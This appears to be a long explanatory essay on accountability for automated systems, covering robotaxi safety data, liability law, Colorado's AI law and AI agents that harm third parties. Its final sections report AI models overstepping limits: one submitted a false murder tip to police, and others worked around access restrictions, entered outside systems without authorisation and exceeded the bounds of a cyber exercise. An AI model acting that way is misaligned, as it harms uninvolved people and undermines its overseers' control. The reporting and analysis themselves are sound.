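The best objection to this effort is that driverless cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do, and for Waymo's cars the evidence is now strong. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by the company's own researchers, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It found that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

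By September 2026 Waymo had published figures for 271 million miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that the cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than the company would expect from human drivers. With an 82% reduction, that works out to about 185 such crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,025 expected from human drivers.

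The IIHS study is independent of Waymo. Teoh and colleagues compared about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas. Companies report scrapes that most drivers would not report to the police, so the researchers read each report and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than the human drivers' rate overall, 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco.

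In the table, a ratio of 0.32 means that Waymo's cars had 32 crashes for every 100 that human drivers had over the same distance. The last column gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
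| Car behind hits the Waymo | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The result for all crashes is convincing, but the results for people outside cars are not. Three cyclist crashes are too few to show whether Waymo is much safer for cyclists than human drivers or much more dangerous. The company's larger data set is more reassuring, with Waymo reporting 86% fewer crashes with injured cyclists in figures from late 2025.

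Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. At the human rate in the IIHS study, we would expect about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result.

The injury rate is also lower partly because nearly half the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to hurt. That is a benefit, but it does not make the car safer for someone crossing in front of it. The study also does not cover freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

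Streetsblog USA (2026) complains that "safer than humans" is too low a standard. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that comparing automated vehicles with how well people could drive would be just as legitimate. Britain has chosen a similar standard. The Act requires authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

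### Five deaths instead of ten

Suppose human drivers kill ten pedestrians each year in a city of a million. Driverless cars replace those drivers and kill five a year, none of whom human drivers would have killed. When the five families ask for an explanation, the company answers that everyone's risk, including that of the people who died, had fallen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. It adds that if it has to answer for every death, it will expand more slowly and human drivers will kill more people.

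This is a good argument for allowing the cars. The philosopher Johann Frick argued in 2015 that we can justify a risky policy to everyone if it improves everyone's prospects in advance, even when we know that some people will end up worse off. Other philosophers think we should also consider how things turn out for those people, and on that view the five have a stronger complaint. But even if Frick is right and all five would have agreed to the change, agreeing to a smaller risk doesn't mean agreeing that nobody has to explain a death afterwards.

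A surgeon who leaves a swab inside a patient has to explain herself, even if her patients die half as often as other surgeons' patients. Her good record is a reason to keep her operating, but the family still wants to know how the swab was left behind.

The average also doesn't show which deaths the company could have prevented. Imagine that two of the five people stepped out too late for any car to stop, and that the other three died because of a fault the company knew about but had not fixed. The company has still saved five lives compared with human drivers, but it could easily have saved three more. Nobody can tell those three deaths from the other two without looking at the recordings of each crash.

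A fall in total deaths does not guarantee that everyone is safer. Suppose 10,000 of the city's people work on its roads, and human drivers used to kill one of them and nine other people each year. If driverless cars kill three road workers and two other people a year, total deaths have halved, but road workers face three times the risk, which they would not have agreed to. No evidence shows that Waymo's cars have had this effect, and their incidents in construction zones near Burlingame injured nobody. But those incidents show why a regulator has to ask who is at risk as well as how many people are.

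The mix of crashes changes when computers drive. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the crashes of driverless and human-driven cars, and notes that a type of crash becomes a smaller share of the total if its rate falls by more than the overall rate. A type whose rate falls by less becomes a larger share. In the IIHS data, two-vehicle crashes in which the vehicle was hit from behind made up 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers' crashes, even though people were less likely to have such a crash with a Waymo than with a human driver. As total crashes fall, the people who still get hurt will increasingly be in situations like this one, and a company that looks only at its average has little reason to study them.

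The company's point about delay deserves more sympathy. If fear of lawsuits postpones the change by a year, five more people die in the imaginary city. Ordinary compensation should not cause such a delay, because a fleet that kills half as many people faces half as many claims. But that advantage disappears if juries make companies pay more than twice as much as a human driver for a death, and $200 million in punitive damages suggests that they might. Bans can also lead to deaths. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, California's restriction puts some passengers into more dangerous cars.

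The safety record is a reason to keep punitive awards proportionate and to lift restrictions once a company has fixed the fault, but not to deny an injured person an explanation of the crash or payment for her treatment. Providing both costs little compared with running a fleet, and the company already has recordings of the crash.

The company also needs some accountability to make its argument. Researchers could calculate Waymo's crash rate only because federal law requires companies to report crashes and Waymo chooses to publish its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other robotaxi companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether their cars have reduced deaths or increased them.

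## Who can impose sanctions and when they change behaviour

A lender saves money by not sending refusal letters, and it may continue until someone makes it more expensive to withhold an explanation than to give one. Sanctions differ in who can impose them and in what they do for the affected person.

| Sanction | Who can impose it | What the affected person gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine | A regulator or a court | Usually nothing, because the state keeps the money |
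| Damages | A court, after someone sues | Money, often years later |
| Loss of permission to operate | The body that gave permission, or a court | Protection from the same system in future |
| Order to repair or delete a system | A regulator or a court | Protection in future, if the repair works |
| Bad publicity | Anyone with evidence | Whatever the company offers to make it stop |

Sanctions can punish a company, compensate the people it harmed or correct its behaviour, but few do all three. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The Commission said that the company's system had wrongly matched customers with suspected shoplifters, and that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused some of those customers. The ban protected future shoppers but did not compensate the people staff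 had already accused. Jake Moffatt's award against Air Canada compensated him but did not require the airline to change its chatbot.

### When a fine is worth risking

Suppose a lender saves $50,000 by not sending notices and risks a fine of $2 million. If it has a 1% chance of having to pay, the fine costs it $20,000 on average, so skipping the notices is still profitable. The fine deters this lender only if the chance of paying is higher than 2.5%, because 2.5% of $2 million is $50,000.

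The chance of paying a fine is lower than the chance of getting caught. If a regulator catches one in ten of the lenders that skip notices, pursues half of them and wins 40% of those cases, a lender that skips notices has a 2% chance of paying. Lawmakers could raise the fine, but a company with only $1 million can't pay $2 million, so its chance of paying must exceed 5% for the fine to deter it.

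Missing notices are especially hard to discover because a borrower may not know that the lender owed her one. If she had received a misleading letter, she could have shown it to a lawyer.

Real managers don't make this calculation very precisely, and they learn about the risk partly from what happens to other companies. In a 2005 study of water pollution from American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that a fine on one mill cut violations across its state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills took the regulator more seriously. Sanctions that didn't include a fine had no detectable effect.

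Publicity can work in the same way. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied press releases about workplaces that had broken American safety rules. He estimated that the regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Both studies concern physical hazards that inspectors can see. Visiting a bank wouldn't reveal that its model is biased, so regulators of AI will probably need more access to records to get similar results.

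### Negligence and strict liability

A company pays for harm under a negligence rule only if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes it pay for harm it causes even if it was careful, though product liability laws usually require the injured person to show that the product was defective.

Imagine a company whose delivery robots sometimes injure pedestrians. A better sensor would cost $30,000 a year and prevent injuries that cost $40,000 a year. Under strict liability, the company buys the sensor because it saves $10,000. It should also buy the sensor under a negligence rule, since a court would consider it careless not to buy it. But the negligence rule works only if an injured person can prove that the sensor was available and would have helped, and the company usually has that evidence.

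Suppose that even with the sensor, the robots cause $25,000 of injuries a year and earn the company $20,000 in profit before any compensation is paid. Under negligence, the company keeps the profit and the pedestrians bear the cost of the injuries, for a combined loss of $5,000. Under strict liability, the company would lose money and stop using the robots. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that negligence encourages companies to be careful, while strict liability also makes them consider whether to carry on an activity at all.

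Strict liability can go too far when a product benefits people the company can't charge. If each robot replaces a van that would have hurt more people, strict liability might lead the company to stop a service that was making the streets safer.

Strict liability suits injuries better than refused loans. Nobody can make a lender pay for every good borrower it turns away, because nobody finds out whether someone who never got a loan would have repaid it. But a court can easily apply a strict rule to missing notices, because it only has to check whether the lender sent the notice.

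### Private lawsuits and public enforcers

Suppose software wrongly costs 10,000 people $300 each. If suing alone costs $5,000, none of them will sue, and the company avoids paying $3 million. If a joint lawsuit costs $500,000, they can each recover $250 after paying for it. Collective claims therefore matter most when a system does a little harm to each of many people, although the lawyers who run them may be tempted to settle for too little.

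A public official can bring the case instead. Illinois and Texas both have laws against collecting people's facial measurements without consent. Illinois lets individuals sue for $1,000 or more per violation, even if they can't prove an injury, while in Texas only the attorney general can sue.

Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015 over its tool for recognising faces in photos, and a judge approved a $650 million settlement in 2021. Many users received nearly $400. Facebook shut the tool down that November. Texas didn't sue Facebook's parent company, Meta, until 2022, in the first case under a law more than a decade old. Texas won a larger settlement of $1.4 billion, but the money went to the state.

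Private lawsuits can also produce absurd results. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the restaurant chain White Castle could owe damages every time an employee scanned a fingerprint at work. The company estimated that this might cost more than $17 billion. Illinois changed the law the next year so that each person could recover only once.

A public enforcer can avoid such cases and can often demand a company's records before suing. But it can do nothing for years, or stop enforcing a rule after an election, as federal agencies recently did with disparate impact in lending. Affected people are safer when the law provides for both public enforcement and private lawsuits.

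### What Colorado's law covers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets only public authorities enforce its new duties. It applies to decisions that companies make from 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new version drops the old law's duty of reasonable care and its requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes. The new law mainly requires companies to explain their decisions, which is close to Lindberg's minimum for accountability.

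The law covers lending, employment, education, housing, insurance, health care and essential public services. It does not cover driving, and it excludes routine scheduling that has no material influence on things like pay or access to work. Of Kun's three examples, only the loan applicant clearly has new rights. The pedestrian has none, and the first responder has them only if the schedule has a material effect, such as cutting paid hours.

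The law has other large gaps. Its employment category covers only actual or possible employer-employee relationships, so a ride-hailing driver who works as a contractor may fall outside it. Many health care providers and insurers are exempt from most of the new duties or can comply by following other rules. The law also excludes fraud prevention technology, and an agency with software like Michigan's could try to use that exclusion.

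The act covers a system only if its output materially influences the decision. In October the attorney general proposed to presume such influence whenever the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that a careful reviewer may agree with the software for independent reasons. That is true, but the applicant, unlike the company, does not know how the decision was made. The draft lets the company rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

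### From the notice to the review

Suppose the woman whose file shows a namesake's default applies for a personal loan in Colorado, and the lender uses a model to refuse her. The lender must tell her beforehand that it uses a model, but a prominent notice on its website is enough. Within 30 days of refusing her, it must describe the decision and the model's role in plain language. It must also explain her rights and how to find out who developed the model and what data it used. The lender can include these explanations in the refusal letter that federal law already requires.

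The law does not expressly require a company to give its reasons, but the attorney general's draft rules do. *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which the Colorado Department of Law published in August, would require a company to give specific reasons and disclose any score that was a principal reason. As under the CFPB's withdrawn circular, a company would break the rules if it could not accurately explain why its system had contributed to the refusal.

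The woman can then ask the lender to correct the default, but nobody has to correct an opinion, a prediction or a score. Under the August draft, she could also have the lender repeat the decision with the corrected data, a right that federal law does not give her.

She can also ask for *meaningful human review*. Colorado requires the reviewer to have training and authority, to look at the evidence, and not to default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind the output. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each insurance claim would fail this test.

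However, the lender must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". This could be a serious weakness if it lets a bank refuse a review whenever checking an applicant's documents would cost more than the bank would earn from a small loan.

The August draft reduces this danger. The company would have to prove that a review was unreasonable, and cost would be only one of seven factors, which include the harm to the person and whether it can be reversed. The rules would presume that a review was reasonable if someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing.

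The draft is less helpful to people who object to the rule itself. In one of its examples, a shop refuses someone a credit card because her credit score is below the shop's threshold. The reviewer only has to check that the system worked properly. The Houston teachers had a similar problem when they argued that their scores measured the wrong thing.

California's new rules, which start on the same day, generally require a business to let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But they apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making, and they exempt many smaller businesses. Colorado has no size threshold and includes systems that merely assist a person.

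### Who pays in Colorado

An applicant who believes a system discriminated against her can still sue under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws. The new law confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable, which would make it harder for a company like Workday to argue that discrimination law does not apply to software vendors. A court divides the fault between the developer and the deployer, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to.

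Suppose a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault. She can collect $70,000 from the developer and $30,000 from the employer. If the developer is bankrupt, she may get only $30,000, because the new law does not make either company responsible for the other's share. The law does void contract terms that shift one company's liability for its own discrimination to the other, so a developer can't pass that liability to an employer who had no way to fix the model.

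The applicant can't sue over a missing notice or a refused review, because only the attorney general can enforce those duties. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Chapter 29* explains that the state's Consumer Protection Act normally also allows district attorneys to enforce it and private parties to sue.

The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Civil penalties* sets a maximum of $20,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the victim is elderly. Each affected consumer can count as a separate violation, so a lender that failed to notify 100 people could owe $2 million, as in the invented example. Until 2019 the ordinary maximum was $2,000, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act*. Under that limit, the same lender would have risked only $200,000, and the fine would have deterred it only if the chance of paying was above 25%.

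Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The attorney general can sue without waiting if the violation can't be fixed, or if they can show that the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This rule is fair to a small employer that misunderstood the law, but it weakens deterrence. If the attorney general discovers that the lender hasn't been sending notices, the lender may be able to start sending them and keep the $50,000 it has saved.

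The exception for knowing violations helps only if the attorney general can prove what the lender knew. If there is a 10% chance of discovery and then a 20% chance of proving knowledge, the lender has a 2% chance of being fined, which is still too low to deter it. The law also doesn't define what counts as fixing a violation. The attorney general should insist that the lender write to everyone it has already refused, as well as to future applicants.

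The legislature provided $46,190 for the law, assuming that the attorney general's department needed 0.4 of an extra post. The money pays for writing the rules, not enforcing them. Armstrong and Vivek (2026), in *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note*, expected no extra posts after the first year because they assumed that companies would obey the law and that existing staff could handle complaints alongside their other consumer cases. The department had first estimated that it needed twice as many staff hours, according to McLeer (2026), in *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis*.

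The attorney general, Phil Weiser, published draft rules on 11 August 2026, revised them on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The law requires final rules by 1 January. Businesses want more time to comply, while consumer groups including EPIC want stronger rules. Weiser's department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw points out that this promise does not bind future decisions, and Weiser's term ends in January.

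Enforcement will probably start after the law takes effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and in April 2026 a federal court temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing it or its replacement. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the pause lasts until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI must file within 28 days of the final rules. A lender that skips its notices in January will have broken the law, but nobody will be able to penalise it yet.

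### Europe's rules on defective products

The EU offers a stronger remedy than Colorado does to the people Colorado leaves out, but a weaker one to some of those Colorado includes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI systems. A pedestrian hurt by a defective automated vehicle could therefore claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after that date.

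She would still have to prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. In a crash case, that might include the vehicle's logs and the software's test results. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely.

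When several companies are liable for the same injury, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. If the company that built the software goes bankrupt, she can still collect everything from a vehicle manufacturer that is also liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can often claim against its importer or representative in Europe. That would make it harder for a company to avoid paying, as Clearview AI has done with its European fines.

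Manufacturers keep some defences. In many countries they can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This leaves a small version of Matthias's responsibility gap, although member states can remove this defence.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so a refused borrower can't use it. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, partly to help people in her position. It would have applied to claims that a company was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output.

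The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Some companies had argued that the revised product rules and the AI Act were enough. Their case was reasonable for physical injuries, but an applicant refused a loan must now rely on data protection law, anti-discrimination law and national rules of evidence. She can claim compensation if the lender broke the GDPR and caused her damage, but she may struggle to prove how its model affected the decision.

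### Do penalties discourage useful products?

Companies often warn that the threat of penalties will stop them from developing useful products, and sometimes they are right. In 2022 Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They estimated that the GDPR had caused about a third of the apps to disappear and cut the number of new ones by half. Sony does not sell its robot dog, Aibo, in Illinois because the dog recognises faces.

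The GDPR applies to almost every app that handles personal data, including hobby projects, whereas a rule about consequential decisions mostly affects organisations such as lenders, landlords and employers. But Colorado's law has no exemption for small organisations, and a landlord with ten flats may find the paperwork hard to manage. The state could make the paperwork easier by publishing standard letters for them to use.

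Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have found evidence in medical technology that liability can both encourage and discourage innovation. Around 1990, patients sued chemical companies that had supplied materials for another firm's faulty jaw implants. Some suppliers stopped selling materials for implants, and Galasso and Luo found that inventors then patented far fewer new implants. A similar problem could occur if courts held the developer of a general-purpose model liable whenever a customer misused it. Colorado's limit on developers' liability sensibly reduces that risk.

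In another study, published in 2017, Galasso and Luo found that patents for medical devices fell after American states limited doctors' liability. One likely explanation is that doctors who face less risk of a lawsuit have less reason to buy safer equipment. Liability can therefore create demand for safer products. Similarly, a lender that might have to justify its refusals has more reason to buy a model it can explain.

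The opposite objection is that companies will treat penalties as a cost of business. In 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began fining parents about $3 for collecting their children late. Roughly twice as many parents then came late. They seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. When the centres stopped charging, parents kept coming late.

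Even an enormous fine can look affordable to a large company. In July 2019, Facebook's shares rose on the news that it would pay a $5 billion privacy fine, which was about a month's revenue. The rise does not prove that the fine was too small, because investors had expected a fine and may have been relieved that it was no larger.

New York City's law on hiring software is more comparable to Colorado's, and it suggests that weak enforcement can be as serious a problem as small fines. Since July 2023, employers using certain automated tools have had to publish a bias audit and notify applicants, or face fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 audits and 13 notices. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their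 tools.

The city relied mainly on complaints, and by mid-2025 it had received two. When it reviewed 32 companies itself, it found one possible violation, while state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. Colorado's fines are much larger, but its attorney general could also miss violations by waiting for complaints from people who never received a notice.

A regulator is more likely to catch violations if it tests companies itself, for example by submitting applications and checking whether the required notices arrive. If 100 lenders fail to send notices and the regulator tests ten of them at random each year, each has a 10% chance of being discovered that year, even if no one complains. The regulator could then fine the worst offenders and publicise the cases, so that other lenders know they could be caught and fined too.

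A company can sometimes treat a penalty as a cost without doing much harm. If a delivery robot dents a parked car and the company promptly pays for the repair, the owner has lost little. But a fine paid to the state does not tell a refused borrower what is in her file. A lender that keeps paying fines instead of sending borrowers letters with its reasons should have to stop using its AI model until it can explain the model's decisions.

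## AI agents that act on people who never used them

Unlike a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi, someone affected by an AI agent may not know that anything has happened. OpenAI's first agent, released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by typing and clicking in a web browser, as Kolt describes. Agents like this use the same forms and buttons as people, so the people they deal with often can't tell that software is acting.

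Suppose a man has booked flights to Lisbon for himself and his sister. He asks his AI agent to find him a cheaper fare. The agent cancels the old booking and buys him a single ticket. The cancellation also removes his sister's seat, and she finds out at the airport.

The airline emailed the cancellation only to her brother, and his AI agent filed the message away. The airline's records show an ordinary login from his account, but he says truthfully that he never meant to cancel her ticket. The company that supplies the agent could look up what happened, but she doesn't know the company was involved. Even if she did, she would have no reference number for the cancellation and no contract with the company. She therefore has no explanation, no one who can answer her questions, and nowhere to go to have the mistake put right.

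She would have been just as stranded if her brother had cancelled the seat himself, but he could have told her why. Because the agent cancelled it, he can't explain what happened, and the company that could find out doesn't know about her.

### What the public can find out about agents

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined how much outsiders can learn about the controls on AI agents. They collected 63 public documents released since 2020, of which 46 were research papers and 17 were other material, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

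They started with existing work on agents, then searched academic databases, conference proceedings and official documentation. They included a document only if it covered a system that does more than reply with text, described at least one mechanism connecting the model to the outside world, and gave enough detail to judge at least two functions. They deliberately favoured detailed documents, so the sample isn't representative. As a check, they searched a large index of research and found 917 distinct records. They read the 15 most promising and added none.

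One person rated each function in each document as clearly described, partially described, too unclear to judge, or shown to be absent. A checkpoint counted only if it came before a consequential action. Asking the same model again did not automatically count as an independent check, and retrying a failed task did not count as recovery. A feedback form counted as a way to contest an action only if the document explained how someone would review the complaint.

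| What the document describes | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

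Three rows add up to 62 because the coder judged that the function did not apply to one document.

Of the 63 documents, 30 clearly discussed effects on third parties, but only one clearly described a way to contest an action. That document was about designing contestable AI in general, so none of the documents about working agents clearly described one.

These figures cover only what is publicly visible. An airline might have an excellent but unpublished procedure for restoring cancelled seats. There is also little reason for a research paper to describe a complaints department, though the 17 other documents showed the same pattern, with 11 clear about tools and only one clear about contesting an action.

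The contrast is partly a result of how Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents. They included only documents that showed how an agent connects to the outside world, which helps explain why most were clear about tools. The contrast also depends heavily on where the coder drew the line between clear and partial, and no second coder checked these judgments. If we count both categories, 46 documents describe some kind of checkpoint and 60 describe records, which is a much smaller gap. The finding about contesting actions is more reliable, because even on this generous count only 29 documents describe a way to do it.

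For the sister, it hardly matters whether a procedure is missing or merely unpublished, because she can't use one that she can't find.

### Seven stages of a cancelled booking

Shi and DiFranzo suggest following a single action through seven stages, from permission to contestation. A company can have logs, human reviewers and a complaints department, but none of them helps if they don't apply to the action in dispute. In the Lisbon case, the stages might look like this:

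| Stage | What it should establish | The sister's seat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission | Who authorised the action, and whom it could affect | Her brother's account could cancel both seats, but she had not agreed to lose hers |
| Action | Which step changed something in the world | The cancellation |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request to its effect, and who can see it | The supplier has a log that she can't see |
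| Checkpoint | When someone could still have stopped it | Her brother approved "the cheaper flight" on a screen that did not mention her |
| Validation | What independent evidence confirmed that the action was right | The agent reread its own summary instead of the airline's passenger list |
| Recovery | What someone can undo or compensate | The airline could have restored the seat until it sold it to someone else |
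| Contestation | Who can object, and who must respond | She has no reference number and no procedure to use |

The agent could cancel both seats because they were on one booking, but being able to cancel a seat doesn't mean having the authority to do it. The supplier could require its agent to get every passenger's consent before cancelling anything. That would have saved the sister's seat, but it would be a nuisance for a parent cancelling a family holiday.

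A better and easier check would have been to warn her brother on screen, before the cancellation, that she would lose her seat too. Asking him to approve every click would probably make things worse, because people who have to approve everything soon stop reading, and human reviewers already tend to go along with the machine. Shi and DiFranzo sensibly want the checks to depend on how hard an action is to reverse. The agent can look up fares without asking anyone, but it should pause before giving up a seat that the airline may not be able to restore.

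Even a good checkpoint leaves the sister relying on her brother. If they had quarrelled, he might have read the warning and pressed the button anyway. She needs protection that doesn't depend on him, and the simplest would be for the airline to email every passenger on a booking when someone cancels it. That email could reach her while the seat was still free, which would help her more than winning a complaint months later.

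### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model wrote that it might have information about the case. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that it left the name and contact fields blank.

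The tip went into spam and never reached the police. If detectives had received and believed it, they might have wasted time on it, raised the hopes of the victim's family or questioned an innocent person. None of these people had used Claude, and no customer was involved, because this was the developer's own test.

The police learned about the tip only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the model submitted it. The White House said that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September. So the tip went unnoticed for more than nine weeks, and Anthropic then took roughly another one or two to notify the police.

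Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of unintended behaviour on real websites, including submitting sensitive forms and getting around restrictions on access. Federal, state and local government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic says it notified each agency and briefed the White House, and that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

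The police were well placed to demand answers once they knew. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that officials met Anthropic's representatives. The department also publicly told technology companies to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The White House's new AI unit, the Super Intelligence Force, could question Anthropic too. A murder victim's family has no comparable power and would probably have to rely on the police to pass on the news and ask questions on its behalf.

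Anthropic said it was modifying its training, and it switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches this behaviour. The company says its new tools blocked every case it described (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

Outsiders can't judge the scale of the problem. Rijo points out that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed or the share of test runs in which the behaviour appeared. Anthropic also withheld most of the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, people who use these websites can't tell whether an incident concerned them.

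Once the tip came to light, it was at least clear that Anthropic should answer for it, because the company had built the model, run the test and kept the records.

### Identifying the agent

If the false tip had carried an identifier, the police could have traced it to Anthropic in July. Alan Chan and colleagues discussed agent identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). These identifiers would work rather like number plates, which let a pedestrian report a car without knowing who was driving. Shi and DiFranzo also want an identifier for each action. The sister would need both, because with only the agent's identifier she could find the company that supplied it, but the company couldn't tell which of millions of actions she was complaining about.

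Identifiers mainly serve the information right. They also make discussion possible, since nobody can question a company without knowing which one to contact.

How much privacy users lose depends on the identifier's design. If a man's agent used the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records and learn that he had visited a debt adviser, a clinic and a divorce lawyer. The supplier could instead issue a new code for each action and keep the list that links codes to customers. The airline would learn that an agent had cancelled the booking and which company supplied the agent, but not what else the agent had done.

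The supplier would still have the list, and the authorities might demand it. The police website let the model leave the name field blank, presumably because some witnesses are afraid to identify themselves. A frightened witness who fills in the form through an agent needs the same protection. A court should therefore have to approve any request for the customer's name, but anyone who receives a message from an agent should be able to see which company supplied the agent.

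Criminals will remove identifiers or fake them. Identifiers are therefore most useful for tracing mistakes by companies that follow the rules, as in Philadelphia.

### Keeping the logs

Logs can help a company find people who don't know it has harmed them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the tests connected it to the real internet.

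Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what the model did. In August 2026 it realised it had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. It then scanned a wider collection of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

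If it had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found the January case this way, and it would probably have missed the false tip too.

But a company finds only the kinds of incidents it searches for. According to Rijo, Anthropic first searched for incidents as severe as the security breaches, and only later for less serious ones like the false tip. That order was reasonable for a security team, but a murder victim's family might have ranked the incidents differently. Outsiders should be able to ask a company to search its logs when they suspect that an agent has affected them.

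Logs directly serve the information right and provide evidence for a dispute or a penalty. They also intrude on privacy more than any of the other remedies. Anthropic was mostly searching records of its own tests and training, but a year of logs from ordinary customers would contain their emails, medical worries and passwords, as well as information about people who, like the sister, never agreed to any of it.

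Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each person only the part of the record she needs. The sister could see the cancellation, the authority the agent relied on, the company responsible and how to get the mistake corrected, but not the rest of her brother's conversation. The supplier could also keep records of consequential actions for a year, delete most other material after a month, and preserve everything relevant once someone complains.

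Shi and DiFranzo also warn that companies can treat detailed logs as a substitute for accountability. The supplier in the Lisbon case could record every click and still have nobody with the authority to compensate the sister.

### Reporting incidents

On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a problem in its own testing. Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. In October Anthropic, the model's developer, published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

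Outsiders benefit from being able to compare two organisations' accounts of the same events. Readers can also use the Institute's figures to calculate that about one run in five went wrong, but they can't calculate a failure rate from Anthropic's report on unintended actions.

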